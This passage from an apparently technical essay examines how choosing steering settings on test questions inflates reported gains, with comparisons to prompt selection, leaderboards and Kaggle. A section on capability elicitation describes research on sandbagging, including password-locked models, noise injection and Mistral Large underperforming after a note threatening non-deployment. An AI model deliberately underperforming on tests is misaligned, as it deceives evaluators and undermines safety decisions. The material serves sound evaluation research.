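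As another control, Feng and colleagues steered randomly chosen activations in Gemma 2, instead of the ones AUSteer selects, on five reasoning and knowledge tasks. Average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 78.2% without steering and 84.0% with the full method. Random selection gained 0.9 points, or 15% of AUSteer's 5.8. They don't say whether they searched for the best steering strength and number of activations for the random control, as they had for AUSteer. If they didn't, a full search could have raised the random gain, and the 4.9-point gap would overstate how much AUSteer's selection contributes.

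## Measurements of the same bias in prompting, model selection and leaderboards

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have compared selection rules on a much larger scale than anyone has in steering, but most of their comparisons don't isolate inflation. Choosing a setting with access to test data can raise the score because the setting is truly better or because it happened to do well on that data, and only the gain from luck is inflation.

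### Prompts chosen with extra labelled examples

In few-shot learning, a language model learns a task from a handful of examples. Early studies reported impressive results, but the researchers often used many more labelled examples to choose the wording of the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how well models perform when researchers choose the prompt using only the few examples.

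Perez and colleagues tested nine models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. Each kind had up to 16 candidate prompts, 12 on average. One rule for choosing a prompt used cross-validation on only five examples. The model predicted each answer from the other four examples, and the prompt with the best average was chosen. Under a second rule, the model predicted each example from the ones before it. For comparison, Perez and colleagues also picked the prompt with the highest accuracy on about 120 other examples.

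The prompts chosen with five examples were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones. In the largest model, the first rule selected the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random selection. Using up to 40 examples in the smaller models didn't clearly help.

Part of the gap is probably luck, because Perez and colleagues apparently scored the best prompt on the same 120 examples used to pick it. If 12 prompts were equally good, and in any pair exactly one prompt was right on a fifth of the questions, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. But the prompts differed widely in quality, so luck probably accounts for less than that. The rest of the gap is regret, the loss from choosing badly with so few examples.

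The same problem affected a comparison between published methods. ADAPET, a method that trains a model on 32 examples per task, had the highest average score on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Perez and colleagues varied two of its training settings, which gave 16 combinations:

| Method and choice of settings | Average score |
|---|---|
| ADAPET, best on the reported examples | 77.2 |
| ADAPET, average over all combinations | 73.9 |
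| ADAPET, chosen with the 32 examples | 73.0 or 73.4, depending on the rule |
| iPET, an earlier method, as published | 76.8 |
| PET, an earlier method, as published | 74.1 |

With the stricter choice, ADAPET fell behind both earlier methods. This doesn't prove that the earlier methods are better, because Perez and colleagues didn't test them the same way and doubted that anyone had designed such methods without validation examples.

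These experiments used tiny sets of examples and models that are now old. Later results on ordinary tuning are more encouraging. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed tuning studies that had recorded both validation and test performance, to look for overtuning, where further search finds a setting that scores better on validation data but worse on test data. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning.

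A steering researcher who switches from choosing settings on the test set to choosing them on a very small validation set may therefore see a large drop in her score that is mostly regret. The drop would be an upper limit on the inflation in her old result.

### Choosing on images from the test domain

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies image classifiers tested on a kind of image absent from their training. For example, a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons might have to recognise objects in sketches. Some earlier papers didn't explain how the researchers chose their settings, so the researchers might have used the test images to choose them.

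Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine training methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they trained networks with 20 random settings, then chose among the same 20 in several ways. They repeated the whole study three times to see how much a lucky search could matter, which took 45,900 networks in total. The table shows accuracy for standard training and for IRM, a method designed to ignore cues that hold only in some domains:

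| Dataset and method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven datasets, standard training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Average of seven datasets, IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Colored MNIST, standard training | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Colored MNIST, IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% |

Over the nine methods, choosing networks on the test domain raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Little of this gain was luck, because the networks were chosen on one fifth of the test domain's images and scored on the rest, which in steering would be called held-out selection. The gain came from choosing on images from the same domain as those used for scoring.

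In Colored MNIST, a handwritten digit's colour is a good clue to its label in training but a misleading one in the test domain, so validation images from the training domains favour networks that rely on colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) describes this problem in networks that did well on validation images but poorly on test images. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) still selected networks using the training domains, to avoid leaking test information, but left open whether a better rule exists.

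Comparing methods under different selection rules would have been misleading. IRM beats standard training by 18.2 points when the IRM model is selected on the test domain and the standard model on the training domains. The lead falls to 11.7 points when both are selected on the test domain, and disappears when neither is. When all methods used the same selection rule, none beat standard training by more than about one point on average across the seven datasets.

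A similar mismatch between validation and test questions may partly explain why Kirtane and Huang's steering gain fell when they chose settings on MathOctopus.

### Publishing the best of several private tests

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 10-point lead corresponds to winning about 51.4% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data from two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

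Their simulated estimates of the benefit vary: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. In a small real experiment, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the benefit is only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes real differences between versions with luck. It argues that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the luck is a bias.

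The objection is fair, and the smaller figure is plausible. With 3,000 votes, one score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical models should be about 14 points too high. The simulation's larger numbers therefore can't be mostly luck at that number of votes.

Arena's answer to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. It pointed out that the two scores have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is within the expected noise. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. If the published intervals are 95% intervals, each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the higher of the two is about 6 points too high on average.

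The inflation in a model's Arena score shrinks after release because new visitors keep voting. If half of a model's votes came after the choice, the average inflation is half as large. For models chosen from more than 10 versions tested in parallel, Arena said it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. A steering researcher who reports a sweep on a fixed test set gets no such correction unless someone collects new questions.

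Even with fresh votes, the leaderboard's fairness is disputed. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that companies could still publish only their highest-scoring version. Arena says that any company may test several versions, within its capacity. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of Singh's colleagues work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

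### Why Kaggle competitions showed little overfitting

The best evidence that reusing a test set can be fairly harmless comes from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Contestants can submit many entries and see each one's score on a public part of the test set. Scores on a private part, hidden until the competition ends, decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each.

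In 34 of the competitions, the score was plain accuracy. The average difference between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points in all but five, and was as likely to be negative as positive. This average covers every entry, but luck mainly inflates the scores of the highest-ranked entries, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% by public score. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the public scores of these entries were only about 1 point too high.

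The size of the test set explains much of this. The insurance competition had 24,532 entries and 59,657 public test examples. Even if all the entries had been equally good, with independent noise and a fifth of their answers differing from a common baseline, the best would have scored only about 0.7 points too high. By the same calculation, the best of 110 steering configurations on 50 questions would score about 16 points too high, more than 20 times as much. The steering grid has far fewer entries, but it has about two per question, while the competition had more than two test examples per entry.

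The Kaggle competitions provide much less evidence about small test sets. Three of the five exceptions had public sets of only 90, 209 and 400 examples. Roelofs and colleagues didn't count them as overfitting, partly because the difference shrank among the very best entries. With so few examples, one part of the test set can be easier than the other, which shifts all the scores together but also makes any overfitting hard to detect. They tentatively suggested a minimum of 10,000 test examples. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) also argues that there is little cause for concern when researchers test a fixed list of models, because machine learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 examples. Few steering studies use test sets close to that size.

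Several other conditions also differ:

- Kaggle entries vary greatly in quality, so real progress can outweigh luck. A steering grid may contain nothing that works.
- Reuse tends to do less harm when each example has many possible answers, according to theoretical work that *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews. Many steering tests offer only two.
- Competitions mainly need the ranking to be right. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) emphasises how well public scores predicted private rankings. A steering paper usually claims a gain of a certain size, which can be inflated even when the ranking is correct.

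One condition favours steering. A researcher who runs a fixed grid once is not adapting to earlier scores, as Kaggle contestants do for months.

### What to expect on 50, 500 and 3,000 questions

The table applies the earlier formula for the highest of many scores to a grid of 100 configurations, each of which flips a fifth of the answers. In the last column, one configuration has a true gain of 12 points, the other 99 have none, and the noise is independent across configurations.

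| Test questions | Inflation, all useless, independent noise | Inflation, all useless, correlation of 0.75 | Inflation, one good configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 points | 8 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 2.5 points | about 0 |
| 3,000 | 2 points | 1 point | about 0 |

On 50 questions, a configuration with a true gain of 12 points scores highest only about three times in ten, because one of the 99 useless ones usually beats it by luck. On average, the researcher would report a gain of about 17 points, but the true gain of her choice would be only 3 or 4. Choosing on 50 separate questions would remove the inflation, but she would still usually choose a useless configuration. Perez and colleagues found this problem of poor choices with small sets of examples. Steering grids with smooth peaks and highly correlated scores should do better, as the small inflation measured in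 steering so far suggests.

On 500 questions, luck is unlikely to produce a gain of 10 points, but it can easily produce a lead of 2 or 3 points over a competing method with a smaller grid. The Arena dispute was about this kind of advantage, where one competitor gets more tries than another.

A sweep on 3,000 questions is closer to the Kaggle competitions. Selection should inflate the score by at most about 2 points, so most of a 5-point gain would remain on new questions of the same kind. A 1-point gain would still need to be confirmed on a separate test set.

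## What selection does to estimates of a model's capability

An evaluator who asks whether a model could help someone break into a computer network wants to know the most it can do. She should try many configurations, because a badly chosen layer or coefficient would hide part of the model's ability. This is a serious argument for choosing configurations on the test set, but it doesn't follow that she should report the highest score.

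### Is the highest score the most a model can do?

It is reasonable for evaluators to want a model's maximum performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities and prioritizes avoiding underestimates. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper bound on the score a model will reach when people use it.

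It also makes sense to report the best configuration rather than the average, because an average over the grid would include coefficients that turn the text into gibberish, which nobody would use. Steering requires access to the model's hidden states, so a steered score describes what someone with that access could do. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in skill, expertise and computing power, so the relevant maximum depends on which users the evaluator is worried about.

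The argument then relies on the highest-scoring configuration being the best one, which is often false on a small test. In the earlier example with 50 questions, a configuration with a true gain of 12 points lost to at least one of 99 useless ones about seven times in ten.

Finally, the argument depends on taking the winner's score as a measure of its ability, although luck may have helped it win. A score of 36 out of 50 measures how the model did on those 50 questions, but a claim about capability usually covers other questions of the same kind. NIST, the US standards agency, separates these two kinds of accuracy in its guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation. The highest score would be exactly right if only those 50 questions mattered and the model gave the same answers every time, but benchmark questions are nearly always a sample of something larger.

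An evaluator concerned with safety may prefer a score that is too high, and can get one by openly adding a margin to the held-out score. The highest measured score might also serve as a cautious estimate, because on average it is at least as high as the true best score in the grid. But for 100 useless configurations with independent noise, the margin it provides is 16 points on 50 questions and 5 points on 500, so a better test would give less protection. This margin also has no connection to how much ability the search failed to find.

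### Questions solved by at least one configuration

A more generous measure counts a question as solved if any configuration in the grid answers it correctly. Write aᵢⱼ = 1 if configuration j gets question i right, and 0 otherwise. For n questions, the two measures are:

best single configuration = maxⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

solved by any configuration = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ aᵢⱼ

The first measure is the accuracy of the best single configuration, which uses the same settings for every question. The second is the accuracy when the configuration is chosen separately for each question, after seeing which ones answered it correctly. If two configurations each answer a different half of the questions correctly, the first measure is 50% and the second is 100%.

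On multiple-choice tests, random guessing alone can bring this measure close to 100%. With four options, the chance that ten independent guesses include the right one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Suppose a model reliably answers 40% of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest. It scores 55% on average in a single run. If its random picks were independent across ten configurations, about 97% of the questions would get a correct answer from at least one configuration. Real configurations often produce the same answers, so the measure rises more slowly, but adding configurations to the grid can never lower it.

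Evaluators use a similar measure called pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that the number of attempts affects the result.

The measure is meaningful when someone can check the answers without already knowing them. For example, a programmer can generate one program with each configuration, run them all against a set of tests, and keep one that passes. The score then describes something she could do in practice, though it takes many runs per task. The fair comparison is with the unsteered model given the same number of attempts. With exam questions, she would need the answer key to know which configuration's answer was right.

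Choosing a separate configuration for each language or each subject on the test set lies between the two measures.

### The share of hidden ability that steering recovers

Elicitation studies often report how much of a model's hidden ability they recovered. Many of them concern sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Researchers can create such a model by training it to answer well only when the prompt contains a password, and can then supply the password to find out what the model can do.

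*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes 48 sandbagging models made from three ordinary ones. Some had a password lock, and others simply had a prompt telling them to answer badly. The researchers tested each one in an honest condition, where it answered as well as it could, and in a locked condition. The two scores give the ends of the scale:

recovered share = (steered accuracy − default accuracy) / (known ability − default accuracy)

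Suppose a locked model answers 40% of questions correctly by default and 70% with its password. A researcher tries a grid of steering configurations on the test questions, and the best one scores 58%. On new questions, the same configuration scores 54%, while the model still scores 40% by default and 70% with the password.

- The apparent recovered share is (58 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 60%.
- The held-out recovered share is (54 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 47%.

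She could claim to have recovered most of the hidden ability in the first case but less than half in the second. Inflating accuracy by 4 points raised the recovered share by 13 points, because the calculation divides by a gap of only 30 points. With a gap of 10 points, the same inflation would add 40 points to the share.

### Taking the best of 500 noisy models

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is close to steering with random vectors. Noise should make a model that isn't sandbagging perform worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the sandbagging before it destroys the underlying ability, so the score goes up.

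They tested 100 strengths of noise with five random draws each, which produced 500 altered models. They divided the highest score by the score without noise and called the result the improvement ratio. They used the same benchmark questions to choose the noise and to report the result.

They did run the same search on honest versions of the models, which shows how much the maximum can rise without sandbagging. The ratios were 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging ones. The sandbagging version had the higher ratio in every pairing of model and benchmark, so luck with the questions doesn't explain the overall result.

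The comparison is less fair than it looks, because a ratio depends on the starting score. A lucky gain of 5 points gives a ratio of 1.07 for an honest model that starts at 70%, but 1.5 for a sandbagging model that starts at 10%. The largest ratios are too big for this to matter, but luck may explain much of the gain behind some of the small ones.

In one case, nobody had told Mistral Large to underperform, but it was given a developer's note saying that anyone who did too well at arithmetic would not be deployed. Its accuracy on 30 word problems was 66.6%. Two versions altered with noise solved all 30. If an altered version still had a two-thirds chance of solving each problem, it would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 tries, so a perfect score by luck would be very unlikely even in 500 tries.

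How much ability the noise recovered is less clear. With a note that rewarded good performance instead, the model's improvement ratio was 1.075. No score can exceed 100%, so its accuracy with this note and no noise (its honest score) was at most 93%, or 28 of the 30 problems. If the honest score was 28, going from 20 right answers to 30 is a recovered share of 125%. A share above 100% means that the highest score includes some luck or that the honest score wasn't the model's full ability, though the excess here is only two problems.

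Tice and colleagues also drew up to 100 random versions of the noise at a fixed strength. The highest accuracy rose with the number of draws, but the gains shrank as it approached the honest level. Some of that rise would occur with any noisy scores.

### How a weak search hides ability

The opposite error is to pick a poor configuration and conclude that the model can't do the task. Selecting on held-out data can cause this if the validation set is too small. The table uses the same grid and assumptions as before, with one good configuration that has a true gain of 12 points and 99 useless ones.

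| Validation questions | Chance of choosing the good configuration | Average held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14% | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 29% | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 57% | 6.8 points |
| 200 | 88% | 10.6 points |
| 500 | nearly 100% | 12 points |

With 25 validation questions, the researcher would choose a poor setting. Her estimate of its effect would be unbiased, but she would miss most of what steering can do. If many settings in the grid worked nearly as well as the best one, she would miss much less, even with a small validation set.

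The effect of too narrow a grid doesn't depend on the number of questions. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) includes an informal test of this. The researchers steered several variants of models with trained-in behaviours, setting the strength for each variant with an automated coherence grader. When they used the lowest of these strengths for every variant, the method tended to reveal less about the models where it had worked well. Using the highest strength did not make the method work well on the models where it had worked badly.

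Separating the data can itself cause an underestimate if a model sandbags on only a few tasks. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an example in which ten tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. One task in the test half measures whether the model would collude with another model. If the model underperforms only on that task, the training half contains no sandbagging for the evaluator to remove. She would measure the low score without bias but still underestimate the model's ability. The same problem arises when an evaluator chooses a layer using validation questions that the model answers honestly.

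Luck raises the reported score and a weak search lowers it, but an evaluator can't count on the two effects to cancel. A narrow grid of useless settings might appear to gain 10 points by chance on a small test, while a wider grid might have included a setting that really gains 20.

### Which error matters more

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model can answer more than 57% of questions about dangerous biology. If the evaluator underestimates the model, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. If she overestimates it, the developer may add safeguards it doesn't need. The first mistake is usually worse, so she should lean toward a high estimate, which she can do without test-set selection. A held-out score of 54% on 200 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 60%. She could therefore require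 safeguards even though the score is below the threshold. But this interval covers only the noise from sampling the questions. It doesn't account for the possibility of a better configuration outside the grid, which is the larger danger here.

Overestimating a model's capability does more harm when the claim is that the model or its developer is hiding something. An evaluator who chose the steering configuration on a small test set could accuse an honest developer because of a gain that was due to chance. To support such a claim, the gain from steering has to hold up on new questions. It should also exceed what the same search achieves on a model that isn't hiding anything, as in the noise experiments.

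When steering is compared with prompting or fine-tuning, unequal effort distorts the difference between the methods in two ways. If steering gets 100 configurations and prompting gets one prompt, the steered score includes more luck, and the prompting score is likely to fall short of what good prompting can do. Suppose the true accuracy of different prompts varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten prompts would then be about 4.6 points better, on average, than one picked at random. Scoring on held-out data removes the luck, but it can't make up for prompts that nobody tried.

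Fine-tuning is a strong alternative to steering when good examples are available. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover a locked ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow range of tasks.

### Tuning without trusted answers

All of this assumes that the evaluator has questions whose correct answers she trusts. She may not have them if the task is too hard for her experts to mark or if the only answers come from another model. In that case she can't choose the layer, strength and token positions by searching for the highest score, and needs another method.

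*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) deals with a related problem. The method compares a model's internal activity when it is honest with its activity when it is sandbagging. An evaluator who knew a password-locked model's password would not need elicitation, so the researchers did not use the password to produce the honest condition. Instead, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer, which partly restores the hidden ability, and used this as a stand-in for honesty. The method needs no demonstrations or training. However, the comparison may identify the parts of the model that respond to a prewritten opening, which may not be the parts that hide the ability.

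A researcher can use the coherence grader in *The Model Organism Lottery* to set the steering strength as high as possible before the text starts to break down. Because this rule doesn't depend on whether answers are right, lucky scores have little opportunity to influence the choice. The chosen strength can still be poor, since coherent text may be wrong.

If she has only 50 trusted answers, there is a good case for choosing by a rule like this and saving all 50 for the final score, because the table above shows that 50 questions would give her little help in choosing from a large grid.

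Tice and colleagues recommend noise injection for cases where an evaluator has no clear examples of high performance to train on. It helps less here than it might seem, because she still needs correct answers or a reliable judge to score the altered models and see which one did best.

If the judge prefers long or confident answers, a search will favour configurations that produce them, and adding more questions won't fix this bias. The same problem arises in training. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that learning from human ratings can't remove sandbagging if the raters can't tell a deliberately weak answer from the model's best. The study of password-locked models found that reinforcement learning from judged answers often recovered the ability, but somewhat less reliably than training on demonstrations.

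### What official guidance says

The International Network says that evaluators should adjust prompts, settings and other parts of the procedure on data separate from the data behind the final result. It calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". For evaluators with a single pool of questions, it suggests a starting point:

- Two to five items for trying things out by hand.
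- About 70–80% of the items for tuning.
- About 20–30% for the final evaluation, which evaluators shouldn't look at while tuning.

This division puts choosing a good configuration ahead of measuring its gain precisely. With 500 questions, 350 to 400 would go to tuning, which is almost always enough to find a configuration that gains 12 points. If steering flips a fifth of the answers, the gain measured on the remaining 100 to 150 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. With only 100 questions in total, the final set would have 20 to 30, and the standard deviation would be 8 to 10 points. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets is what usually matters.

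The UK AI Security Institute's protocol describes the three-way split in more detail. The institute says its checklist covers pilot studies, suitable baselines and avoiding data leakage, where information from the test questions influences the evaluator's choices. Its researchers also report negative results to each other, which makes it easier to see how many attempts came before a success.

Under the guidelines of METR, a research organisation that tests models' ability to work autonomously, evaluators improve a model's setup on development tasks and then score it on test tasks, but they may also correct easily fixable failures that appear during the test. METR says such corrections lower the risk of missing abilities within reach, though they can take a lot of labour.

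A program error that cuts off the task instructions clearly warrants such a repair, since the result doesn't measure the model's ability. Choosing a different layer because steering there produced more correct test answers is test-set selection, even if the evaluator calls the old layer a fault. A genuine repair can also inflate the score if the evaluator reruns only the failed tasks. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at every task would pass three quarters of the tasks if each failure got a second try. Rerunning every task and counting only the new results would remove this advantage.

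## Practices that keep a steering result sound

A researcher can deal with selection bias by choosing the configuration on different questions from the ones she reports results on, or by correcting the reported result for the number of settings she tried. Using separate questions is usually better because it gives an estimate of how large the gain is, while a correction often shows only that the gain is larger than luck would produce.

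### Three sets and one final run

In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared steering methods on several kinds of task. To test whether steering improves mathematical reasoning, they split the 500 problems of MATH-500 into 160 for building vectors, 60 for choosing the layer, strength and other settings, and 280 for testing. They ran each chosen configuration once on the 280 test problems, then used it unchanged on 40 problems from AMC 2023 and 30 from AIME 2024, two American school mathematics competitions.

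Choosing the setting on 60 problems and testing it on the other 280 prevents test-set selection and loses little precision. If steering flips a fifth of the answers, the measured gain of one setting has a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 280 problems, compared with 2.4 on all 340. If all 340 had been used for both selection and testing, the best of 15 useless settings could have appeared to gain about 4 points.

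The best steering method in each of the three models gained between 0.7 and 3.2 points on the 280 test problems. But picking the best method is another choice made on those problems. Among five useless methods with independent noise, the best would appear to gain about 3 points, so these gains are no larger than luck could produce.

Freezing the steering configuration for AMC and AIME prevents a researcher from retuning on every new benchmark, but the results are still noisy because the sets are small. With one method, a Qwen model solved 8 AIME problems instead of 3, which raised its accuracy from 10% to 27%, and a Llama model solved 1 instead of 2.

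A split doesn't stop a researcher from deciding how much coherence to give up after she sees the test scores. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) avoids this kind of problem with an explicit formula for scoring each setting:

score = w_L × L + w_V × ΔV

Here L is the average logical quality of the answers, and ΔV is the gain in value alignment over the unsteered model. The two weights are equal. The search used 132 scenarios, and the final evaluation used another 132. Researchers can easily write down such a rule before the search.

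### How separated questions leak back together

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two models away from sycophancy, using vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. They point out that choosing the coefficient on the test data would inflate the results, so they split 300 questions into a tuning half and a test half, and repeated this with several random seeds.

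They then gave each vector the coefficient that was chosen most often across five tuning sets, and used it on all three of their test sets. A question in one test set could therefore influence the coefficient by appearing in another seed's tuning set. By their reconstruction from the released code, this affected 19, 18 and 22 questions in the three test sets of 150 questions each, which left 85–88% of the test questions held out.

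This leak probably had little effect. Even if all eight non-zero coefficients tested were useless, the best would appear to gain about 5 points on 150 questions. If 15% of the reported questions were also used to choose the coefficient, the leak inflated the result by at most about 0.8 points, while the three main role vectors lowered the Gemma model's rate of sycophantic answers by about 9 points.

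Pooling can leak far more than this. If a researcher independently splits the questions into tuning and test halves five times, a question in one split's test half has a 94% chance of appearing in at least one of the other four tuning halves. She can avoid the problem by fixing a single test set before any tuning, or by using the settings chosen on each split only on that split's test half.

Information can also leak between nearly identical questions. Kelkar and colleagues showed each question with its two answers in both orders and kept both versions in the same half of the data. Cai and colleagues, who recorded AI agents working through tasks on a computer, kept all the steps of each task in the same set. This grouping requires no extra runs, but the researcher has to know which examples are related.

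### Nested cross-validation for small benchmarks

Some benchmarks are too small to divide three ways. Nested cross-validation lets every question count toward the reported result, but no question helps to choose the setting used to answer it. Suppose a researcher has 200 questions and a grid of 110 configurations:

1. Divide the questions into five groups of 40, and set one group aside.
2. Divide the other 160 questions into four groups of 40.
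3. Build vectors from three of these groups and score all 110 configurations on the fourth. Do this four times, so that each group serves once for scoring.
4. Pick the configuration with the highest average score over the 160 questions.
5. Rebuild its vector from all 160 questions, and use it to answer the 40 questions set aside in step 1.
6. Repeat steps 2–5 with each of the other four groups set aside, then combine the answers to all 200 questions.

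The inner loop (steps 2–4) chooses a configuration, and the outer loop measures how well the choice works on new questions. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends this design for small datasets and credits Varma and Simon with showing that it greatly reduces the bias. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) used it to choose among many prediction methods, partly because all observations could then contribute to the evaluation.

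The main cost is computation. Scoring every configuration once on all 200 questions takes 22,000 steered answers, while the procedure above takes 88,200.

Five-fold cross-validation takes almost no extra computation if the steering vectors come from separate data, because each configuration then produces the same answer to a question however the researcher groups the questions. She can run the sweep once and save which answers were right. She then picks the best configuration on four groups, looks up its score on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once.

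The invented study of arithmetic problems shows how this works with two groups of 50 questions. The setting chosen on the validation questions is layer 15 with coefficient 1, which gains 2 points on the test questions. The setting chosen on the test questions is layer 15 with coefficient 3, which gains 4 points on the validation questions. The average gain over all 100 questions is 3 points, close to the true gain of 4, and computing it requires no new runs.

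In that example, the two groups yielded different coefficients, so nested cross-validation measures the whole selection procedure rather than one configuration. A researcher who wants to publish a single setting can rerun the search on all the questions, and should report how much the choices varied between groups.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that nested cross-validation can't fix wrong labels, unrepresentative data or related examples on both sides of the outer split. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary cross-validation inflated accuracy most with only a few hundred examples, a common size for steering benchmarks. Nested cross-validation removed the inflation, but its estimates varied more.

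### Choosing layers from the training data

A smaller grid takes fewer runs and makes a poor choice less likely. The separation index d′ is a way to shrink the grid without using any validation or test answers. It measures how well the training examples that show a behaviour separate from those that don't, along the direction of the steering vector. At each layer, the researcher computes it as follows:

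1. Take the hidden states that she used to build the vector.
2. Reduce each one to a single number, its position along the steering direction.
3. Divide the distance between the two groups' means by the typical spread within a group.

In symbols,

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

where + marks the examples that show the behaviour and − marks the others. In the earlier example with two numbers per hidden state, the steering vector was (2.5, −0.5). Multiplying each hidden state by the vector, number by number, and adding the results gives 7 and 11.5 for the A copies and 2 and 3.5 for the B copies. The means are 9.25 and 2.75, and the variances are 5.06 and 0.56, so d′ = 6.5/1.68 = 3.9.

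Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets and found that steering was more reliable when the two groups were better separated. Hundia and colleagues used d′ to choose layers. They compared the full sweep of 110 runs with a search over five coefficients at only the one or three layers with the highest d′. The table shows the median share of the best layer's gain that the smaller searches kept on the test questions:

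| Task and readout position | Top layer (5 runs) | Top three layers (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some losses were much larger than the medians. In Gemma, steering at the top three layers raised the rate of hallucinated answers, the target behaviour, from 32% to 76%, but steering at the best layer raised it to 96%. In open-ended text, the results depended heavily on the readout position, and some choices were far from the best layer. The test sets were also small, with 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts, so the median shortfall of 2 points in multiple choice equals one question.

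Searching fewer configurations reduces the inflation from test-set selection but doesn't remove it. On 50 questions, the best of 15 useless configurations would appear to gain about 11 points, compared with 16 for the best of 110.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, ranked layers by a related measure, how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction at the last token of the prompt. Searching only the 15 highest-ranked layers took an average of 39.8% fewer trials to reach 95% of the best score found. That score is the one that guided the search, so the result doesn't show how well the chosen setting works on new questions.

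Using one fixed layer for every behaviour saves runs, but it can make a good vector look useless. Some behaviours respond to many neighbouring settings, while others respond only within a narrow range that the fixed layer can miss.

Good separation doesn't guarantee good steering. Cai and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' method, which steers the attention heads with the most accurate classifiers. One task was to make a model end every answer with a fixed sentence. On 40 validation examples, 650 of the 1,152 heads gave perfect classification, so accuracy couldn't determine which 48 to steer. Steering the selected heads never produced the sentence.

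### Selection sets that are too small

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing traits, such as rhyme or a formal tone. For each trait, they tried two layers and five coefficients on five randomly sampled questions. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They kept the combination with the highest trait rating whose average coherence was at least 75, then searched around its coefficient in steps of 0.1. They stopped early if a setting did well enough on both ratings.

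Five questions are too few to distinguish between coefficients that differ by 0.1. If the ratings of single answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five has a standard deviation of about 9, and a change of 0.1 in the coefficient is unlikely to have an effect that large. Some settings will also pass the coherence limit by luck and produce worse text later.

Subbiah and colleagues then showed how well each trait could be steered on the same kind of question with the same judge, and described this as the best case. Many traits were weaker when they used the vectors to steer summaries and emails. They attribute this to the change of task, but some of the drop could come from choosing settings that scored well by chance. The two sets of results also used different judge models and rating scales. Testing the chosen settings on new questions of the original kind would show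 how much luck contributed.

Some traits that seemed impossible to steer may also have had a good setting that the five questions failed to identify.

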